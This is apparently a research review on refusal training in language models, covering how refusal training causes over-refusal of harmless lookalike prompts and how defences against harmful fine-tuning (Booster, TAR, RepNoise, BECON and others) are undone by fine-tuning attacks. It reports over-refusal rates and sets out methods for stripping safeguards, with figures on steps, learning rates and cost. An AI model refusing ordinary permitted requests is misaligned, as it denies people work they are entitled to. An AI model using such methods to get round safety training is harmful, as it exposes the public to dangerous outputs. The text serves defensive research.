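### How refusal training pulls on harmless lookalikes

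Adding harmless lookalikes to the data may not be enough, because the refusal pairs keep pulling on them during training. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, describe this pull in terms of gradients. For a harmless prompt x that resembles a harmful one, define the margin

m = log p(refusal | x) − log p(helpful answer | x)

The model leans towards refusing when m is positive. Let ḡ be the average gradient on the refusal pairs, and let g_r and g_h be the gradients of the prediction loss for the refusal and the helpful answer to x. A small step on the refusal pairs changes the margin by about

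η ḡ · (g_r − g_h)

If ḡ aligns more with g_r than with g_h, the step makes the model more likely to refuse x, even though x was not in the batch and its label is correct. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradients on refusal pairs aligned more with g_r. They were also similar to one another and concentrated in a few directions, so their effects added up. The gradients on the harmless lookalikes varied more.

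The method that Chen and colleagues propose removes part of the gradient on each lookalike. If the columns of V are the main directions of the refusal gradients, the program replaces g_h with

g_h − VVᵀg_h

and leaves the refusal pairs' gradients alone. For a small step, the remaining part still lowers the loss on the helpful answer, unless g_h lies entirely within the refusal directions. The paper reports relative gains of up to 14.03% in reducing over-refusal and 1.20% in safety over the second-best methods.

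These shared directions are a reason to expect durable refusals to come with durable over-refusals. If alignment training makes the refusal of a harmful prompt less sensitive to certain weight changes, it should do the same for the refusal of a harmless lookalike that depends on those changes. Removing the shared part of the gradient might still allow over-refusals to be corrected, because the correction would then act through other directions. Chen and colleagues use this technique during alignment, so they do not test it as a repair to a finished model.

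Fail-closed alignment adds a further risk because it makes the model keep learning new ways to refuse the same prompts. Once the more specific signs of harm are gone, the model may rely on harmless wording that the prompts share. It could then refuse indiscriminately, which Coalson and Hong try to prevent by including harmless prompts.

Spreading refusals across a model's components does not always increase over-refusal. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem measured how much individual components contributed to refusals after three kinds of training. In Gemma-2-9B, the contributions were fairly even after supervised training, when the model refused 36.0% of the XSTest prompts, and after a form of preference training called ORPO, when it refused 31.6%. After training on written reasoning about whether to refuse, the contributions were uneven and the model refused only 0.8%. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, ORPO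 spread the contributions more widely than supervised training did, and the model refused fewer harmless prompts, 34.4% compared with 59.6%.

### What Booster's accuracy suggests about over-refusal

After fine-tuning on film reviews alone, the Booster model was 92.9% accurate, against 81.5% for the plainly trained model. This is the best evidence that a durable defence need not worsen over-refusal. Huang and colleagues conjecture that plain training overfits the model to refusals and that Booster's penalty prevents this by giving training a second objective.

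The rest of their results fit the first half of the conjecture. When compliance pairs replaced 5% of the reviews, the plain model's accuracy rose to 91.7%, although it had fewer reviews to learn from. Compliance pairs contain no film reviews, but they teach a model to stop refusing. At 10% compliance pairs, the two models had nearly the same accuracy, 93.1% and 93.2%. Overfitting is also likely because Huang and colleagues' alignment training used only refusal pairs, for 20 passes. Xue and colleagues' model refused every trigger under similar conditions.

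The second half of the conjecture is weaker. Vaccine reached 90.8% on the clean reviews and RepNoise 90.3%, so most of the improvement does not depend on Booster's penalty. Vaccine only adds a disturbance to the refusal training and has no second objective. The accuracy score also counts both refusals and wrong classifications as errors, so it cannot confirm that refusals caused the gap.

If they did, the plain model's excess refusals survived 20 passes through 1,000 harmless examples, so over-refusal can apparently persist without any defence. But film reviews have little in common with harmful prompts, and the matched examples worked far better on mathematics and database queries than on lookalikes. A more direct test would be to give the Booster and plain models the XSTest prompts before and after later fine-tuning.

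### Changing what a model refuses

A developer may later want to change the model, either by teaching it a new task or by changing which requests it refuses. Defended models can do the first. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems with 10% compliance pairs, the accuracies were:

| Model | Plain refusal training | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 16.1% | 13.6% | 18.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59.5% | 52.5% | 58.4% |
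| Qwen2-7B | 66.8% | 63.6% | 70.0% |

Booster lowered scores little or not at all here, while Vaccine lowered them by a few points on every model. TAR, which lowers general ability, may differ.

With this defence, removing a refusal is harder than adding one. A developer can make the model refuse something new by training it on more refusal pairs, which Booster's penalty does not directly oppose. But making it answer something it now refuses requires training on the kind of example the defence resists. Suppose a model refuses all questions about lethal doses of medicines, and the developer later decides that it should answer them for poison-control staff. Each training example would pair a prompt that the model treats as harmful with an answer that fulfils it. The gradient on such a pair is the same whether the person running the training is correcting a policy or attacking the model.

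If the 100 compliance pairs among the 1,000 later examples in the Booster experiment had been a developer's correction, Booster's low harmful score (8.3, against 33.7 for plain training) would mean that the model had not learned most of it. A real correction would be narrower than this mixture of harmful requests, and nobody knows whether a defended model could learn one without losing its other refusals.

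A search limited to preprints from 2026 found no test of revising refusals in a model trained to make them durable. The nearest result is from Nguyen and colleagues, who compared three ordinary training methods and concluded that none produced refusals that were at once spread over many components, harmless to general ability and correctable with small, targeted edits. The edits they studied shift the model's activations while it runs, so the finding is weak evidence about retraining. Three methods are also too few to establish that the goals conflict in principle.

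Even without a durable defence, a correction can look more complete than it is. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) first trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it misbehave on unrelated questions, and then on 10,000 helpful, honest and harmless answers. Misaligned answers to the standard questions fell to 0.1%. But the model still misbehaved substantially on two of the eight questions when given a system prompt about coding, which resembled the original bad data. A developer who corrects a mistaken refusal policy should therefore test prompts that resemble the original refusal pairs as well as ordinary ones.

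Unlike an attacker, the developer has the weights from before the alignment stage. It can correct the data and repeat that stage without having to overcome the defence, although each repeat means going through the slower training again. *RISA* (2026), a method for settings where policies change too often to retrain each time, leaves the weights alone. It checks the model's first answer with rules and a probe of its hidden states, then keeps the answer, replaces it with a refusal or generates a new one. A provider can apply either remedy to a model it hosts. People who have already downloaded an open-weight model keep the old refusals unless they replace their copy, add such a check themselves or train against the defence.

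## What happens when the later training is longer, stronger or different

Most results so far come from the defences' designers, and most tests used a single recipe for the later fine-tuning. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried slightly different recipes on the designers' published models for two defences, RepNoise and TAR. RepNoise pushes a model's internal states for harmful text towards random noise, and TAR trains a model against long simulated attacks. Changing the random seed, the training program or the data was enough to overturn the original conclusions.

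### Repeating the original tests

The RepNoise paper reported that a defended Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 compliance pairs. The program behind that result always presented the pairs in the same order, so every run gave identical results. Qi and colleagues shuffled the pairs, kept everything else the same and ran each test five times. The original figures fell within the range of their results, but at two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same training. The defence made no difference when a widely used training program replaced the designers' own.

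The TAR tests concern hazardous biological knowledge because Tamirisa and colleagues had reported only marginal results for refusals. TAR had lowered the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of this knowledge to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. In the original paper, two of three fine-tuning runs did not raise it, and the third raised it to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues repeated each run five times, the best repeat of each exceeded 60%, close to the model's accuracy before TAR.

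Part of the problem was that the original paper summarised its results as an average over 28 variants of fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that one method largely broke the safeguard, but it accounted for only two of the 28. The average is a reasonable guide for a developer who worries about accidents, but less so for one who worries about attackers, who can pick the method that works.

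These failures also cast doubt on the explanations of how the defences work. In two of the original TAR tests, the gradients were extremely large in the first few steps and the loss rose sharply. Qi and colleagues suspect that these early updates damaged the model. A loss that steep would be close to the opposite of a flat region, and the protection largely disappeared when the training was more stable. RepNoise is meant to remove harmful information, but fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples restored much of the model's ability to answer harmful questions, so the information must still have been there.

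### Forty attempts on each model

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) replaced the single recipe with a search. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had published. They subjected each model to nine kinds of tampering, meaning changes to the weights or internal activations that can weaken safeguards. Six fine-tune the model on harmful data, two fine-tune it on ordinary text from books, and one alters the activations while the model runs.

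For each model and each kind of fine-tuning, Hossain and colleagues used a program to try 40 combinations of settings, with earlier results guiding the choice of later ones. They discarded every run that reduced the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10%, and reported the highest StrongREJECT score among the rest. The accuracy limit keeps the results realistic. Without it, the most harmful run of one method lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%, which would leave the model of little use to an attacker.

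The worst score exceeded 0.74 for all 21 models, and was between 0.86 and 0.90 for the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Larger size didn't protect models either. In a smaller trial with one kind of harmful fine-tuning, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, while the version with 8 billion weights scored 0.83.

Taking the highest of up to 40 scores exaggerates the damage a little, since some runs score high by chance. But defended and undefended models went through the same search, so the comparison between them is fair.

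Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. On the last two models, Booster and three other defences each kept the average score over the malicious kinds of tampering within 0.04 of the undefended baseline. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. T-Vaccine left the average at 0.70 or higher on the Llama models, while their MMLU-Pro scores fell from around 0.4 to around 0.08; guessing among the ten options would give 0.10. The T-Vaccine paper measured accuracy only after fine-tuning on a customer's task, so it could not have revealed this drop.

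A faulty implementation seems unlikely to explain Booster's failure. When Hossain and colleagues tested their version against a milder attack on Llama-2-7B, the defended model scored 0.03 and the undefended one 0.18. Their use of the default settings is a more plausible explanation, because the Booster paper chose those settings for other models and warned that the best values vary.

The published TAR model kept some of its refusals. After malicious tampering, it still refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and its worst StrongREJECT score was 0.12 lower. But it was much less capable even before tampering, with an MMLU-Pro score of 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. In 22% of its answers it did not give the letter the question asked for, but a grader that did not penalize this raised the score only to 0.24. A less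 capable model also writes less useful harmful answers, which lowers its StrongREJECT score, so the refusal rate is better evidence that some of the defense lasted.

### The same defences under a limited attack

Several of these defences were never meant to withstand unrestricted training on harmful data, so Hossain and colleagues ran a weaker test. The later fine-tuning lasted at most 64 steps, with 16 examples per step, and only 2% of the data was harmful. This limited the training to about 1,000 examples, of which roughly 20 were compliance pairs.

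They also tuned the defences this time. For each model the search had three stages:

1. The program looked for the most damaging fine-tuning settings within the limits, using the undefended model.
2. It looked for the defence settings that best withstood that particular run.
3. It searched again for the most damaging settings, this time against the tuned defence.

Without the third stage, a defence might have looked strong only because the program had fitted it to one run.

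Tuned Booster cut the StrongREJECT score after tampering from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, which is almost complete protection. On Llama-3-8B, it cut the score only from 0.56 to 0.41. A version of TAR lowered the score from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The difference between models is somewhat expected, because Booster also had its lowest score on a Qwen model in its designers' comparison of three models.

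Tuning made the defences stronger and less damaging to the model's accuracy. Booster's default settings lowered the MMLU-Pro score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.14, while the tuned settings lowered it by 0.08, which is still more than a sixth of the model's accuracy. The Booster paper measured accuracy mainly on the customer's task, where the defence did not seem to reduce it.

The weaker test was milder in one respect than the tests in the Booster paper, which ran for 2,000 updates with up to 20% compliance pairs. But it was also harder, because the program searched for the most damaging settings. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limits again, every version of Booster and TAR in this comparison scored at least 0.82, whether or not it had been tuned.

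### A defence built for a bounded attacker

An attacker who has the weights can also train for longer with the same recipe. Zloczower and colleagues argue that this will inevitably weaken current defences. They surveyed fifteen and found that each builds in some limit on the attacker, such as the size of the disturbance in Vaccine or the number of simulated steps in Booster and TAR. RepNoise acts only on the model's internal states at the time of the defence, and later training can form new ones. SEAM and a method called SDD link harmful abilities to ordinary ones, so that learning the harmful ones should damage the ordinary ones, but nothing maintains that link once someone else is training the model.

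Zloczower and colleagues argue that training the defence for longer doesn't remove the problem, because the developer commits to one set of weights first, and the attacker then sees them and decides how much training to do.

The argument shows only that protection isn't guaranteed beyond the limit the developer chose. A defence could still work beyond that limit, much as refusals carry over to prompts outside the training set. Unlimited training can change any model, so the practical question is how much training an attacker needs to undo the defence.

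To measure this, Zloczower and colleagues fine-tuned their 24 defended models, six for each of four chat models, on 9,000 compliance pairs. They made three passes through the data, or 3,375 steps, at each of three learning rates. That gave 72 defended runs and 12 undefended ones. At 21 points along each run they measured the average StrongREJECT score and the accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions.

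All 72 defended models were more harmful at the end than at release, by 0.372 on average, though the smallest rise was only 0.022. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended almost as harmful as the undefended one, scoring between 0.515 and 0.527 compared with 0.528. Defending a model also often did little to delay the rise. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model.

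### What the attacker is left with

The accuracy figures matter here too. The table gives four of the runs at the highest learning rate:

| Defence and model | StrongREJECT score at the end | Accuracy at release | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr-7B-beta | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| Vulnerability-aware alignment, Qwen3-8B | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
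| Vulnerability-aware alignment, Zephyr-7B-beta | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

The Vaccine model became both more harmful and more capable, which is the worst outcome for the developer. CTRAP is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model, but accuracy fell by only about 7 points. Vulnerability-aware alignment did much better on Qwen3-8B. Harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell, while accuracy dropped to roughly the level of guessing, so the attack failed even though the final model was more harmful than the one the developer released.

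Zephyr with vulnerability-aware alignment is the one clear case of refusals that lasted. Its score never rose above 0.069 at any learning rate. But it started with an accuracy of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr, so the protection would have made the model worse for ordinary users even before any later fine-tuning. The published TAR model followed the same pattern. However, losing ability does not by itself make refusals last, since T-Vaccine ruined the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores and still left the models easy to attack.

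These are single runs with one collection of harmful data. Zloczower and colleagues also used the same 600 questions to choose settings for four of the six defences. They note that three passes is a finite budget too, so they cannot say whether the Zephyr model would hold out beyond that.

### Why small harmful gradients may not slow an attacker much

The hundredfold delay from cutting the sensitivity s to a tenth in the two-outcome model assumed plain gradient descent, where a smaller gradient also means a smaller step. Adam works differently. It divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients, so the steps stay about the same length however small the gradients become. If each step has length d, a model that complies with probability 0.02 needs about

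3.9 / (s × d)

steps to reach even odds. A tenfold cut in s then buys a tenfold delay instead of a hundredfold one. Llama-2-7b-Chat lost its refusals after five updates in the early study with ten compliance pairs, so a tenfold delay would mean 50 updates. Zloczower and colleagues ran 3,375.

The same division may explain why Booster does well when compliance pairs are a small part of the data. The customer's own examples then dominate the running average, so a small harmful gradient stays small relative to theirs. When every example is a compliance pair, the harmful gradient alone determines the average, so Adam scales it back up. This explanation is an inference from the formula. The tests with mixed data and those with purely harmful data also differ in length and in the number of compliance pairs, and none of these studies separates the effects.

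Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They argue that flattening the loss alone is unlikely to work, because a flatter loss lets an attacker train stably at a higher learning rate. They also prove that, for a broad class of defences that slow training, including their own, an attacker with enough knowledge can restore the original speed with an overhead that grows only in proportion to the size of the model.

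Their experiments, which concern hazardous knowledge rather than refusals, show that the TAR defense can appear strong or nearly useless depending on the learning rate. At the highest of five rates, a model defended with TAR relearned the material in about 66 steps, and one defended with RepNoise in about 33. At the lowest rate, the TAR model had learned almost nothing after 510 steps.

### The defenders' reply

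Many of these defences were designed for fine-tuning services. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes defences built into the alignment stage as meant for deployment by the platform that runs the model. The platform sets the length and learning rate of the training, and compliance pairs are usually a small share of the data. A defence that fails after thousands of steps on compliance pairs alone may still be useful in that setting. This argument is fair for Vaccine and Booster, but it doesn't apply to RepNoise or TAR, whose designers explicitly set out to protect open-weight models.

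BECON, a 2026 defence from the group behind Antibody, makes the comparison easier because Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, tested it in both settings. It combines a penalty much like Booster's with a second term, which makes the harmful loss curve steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others. Such a shape should force gradient descent to take small steps. For the service setting, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, mostly mathematics problems. The harmful scores were:

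| Share of compliance pairs | Plain refusal training | Booster | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 15.6 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 15% | 19.1 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| 20% | 23.9 | 9.1 | 3.7 |
| 25% | 27.9 | 13.5 | 7.1 |

For the open-weight setting, they trained on compliance pairs alone and varied the number of passes through the data:

| Passes | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
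| 5 | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 50.6 | 16.3 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 54.5 | 15.7 | 27.5 |
| 50 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 50.2 |
| 100 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 52.5 |

BECON looks excellent after five passes, is worse than RepNoise after 20, and is hardly distinguishable from either competing method after 100. A paper that tested only up to ten passes could have reported that the problem was solved. Nguyen and colleagues say that their method slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

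### What a fine-tuning service can expect

The results support a provider using a defence such as Booster as one layer among several. Limits on customers' training are part of the protection, so the provider has to enforce them. If customers can choose the number of passes or the learning rate, a test with fixed values is weak evidence of how well the defence will work in that service.

A provider can also use a method that needs no special alignment stage, such as Lisa, which alternates between the customer's data and safety examples during later fine-tuning and limits how far the weights drift. In the tests of BECON with 20% compliance pairs, Lisa's harmful score on the mathematics task was 5.9, better than Booster's 9.1, but the model solved only 9% of the problems, compared with about 16% for Booster. On the film reviews, Booster had the better harmful score, 14.3 compared with 22.9 for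 Lisa. With either method, the provider still needs to check the finished model on harmful prompts before hosting it.

Unfamiliar harmful data remain the largest gap. According to the survey, nobody has systematically tested Booster on harmful examples from outside BeaverTails and similar collections. Nguyen and colleagues likewise warn that BECON may protect less against harmful behaviour unlike that in its own training data. This matters in practice because the harmful exchanges a company accidentally uploads from its chat logs won't come from BeaverTails.

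### What changes when the weights are public

Nobody can enforce a limit on further training of an open-weight model, and cost is not much of an obstacle. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), even an attack that takes thousands of steps may need only minutes and tens of dollars. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that developers should treat testing under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before release, because current safeguards typically fail. This means judging a model's danger by what it could do once its refusals are removed.

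*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that defended open-weight models were also vulnerable to methods that need no fine-tuning.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model may survive later training better than teaching the model to refuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a study in which removing text about biological hazards from the pretraining data made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning hazardous biological capabilities later as defences added after pretraining did. The best methods for removing knowledge from a finished model withstood only several hundred training steps when other researchers attacked them. Filtering suits narrow, specialised knowledge, but it would be much harder to filter out everything a model might need for fraud or harassment.

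Most people who fine-tune an open-weight model are not attacking it, though, and Qi and colleagues argue that protecting them from accidents would be real progress. They compare this to the rating of safes, which certifies only that a safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. TamperBench contains some evidence that such a limited goal is achievable. After the most damaging fine-tuning on ordinary books, CRL, a defence that trains a model's internal states for harmful prompts to cluster together, lowered the average score from 0.35 to 0.26. It made no difference against malicious tampering, where the average was 0.85 with and without it.
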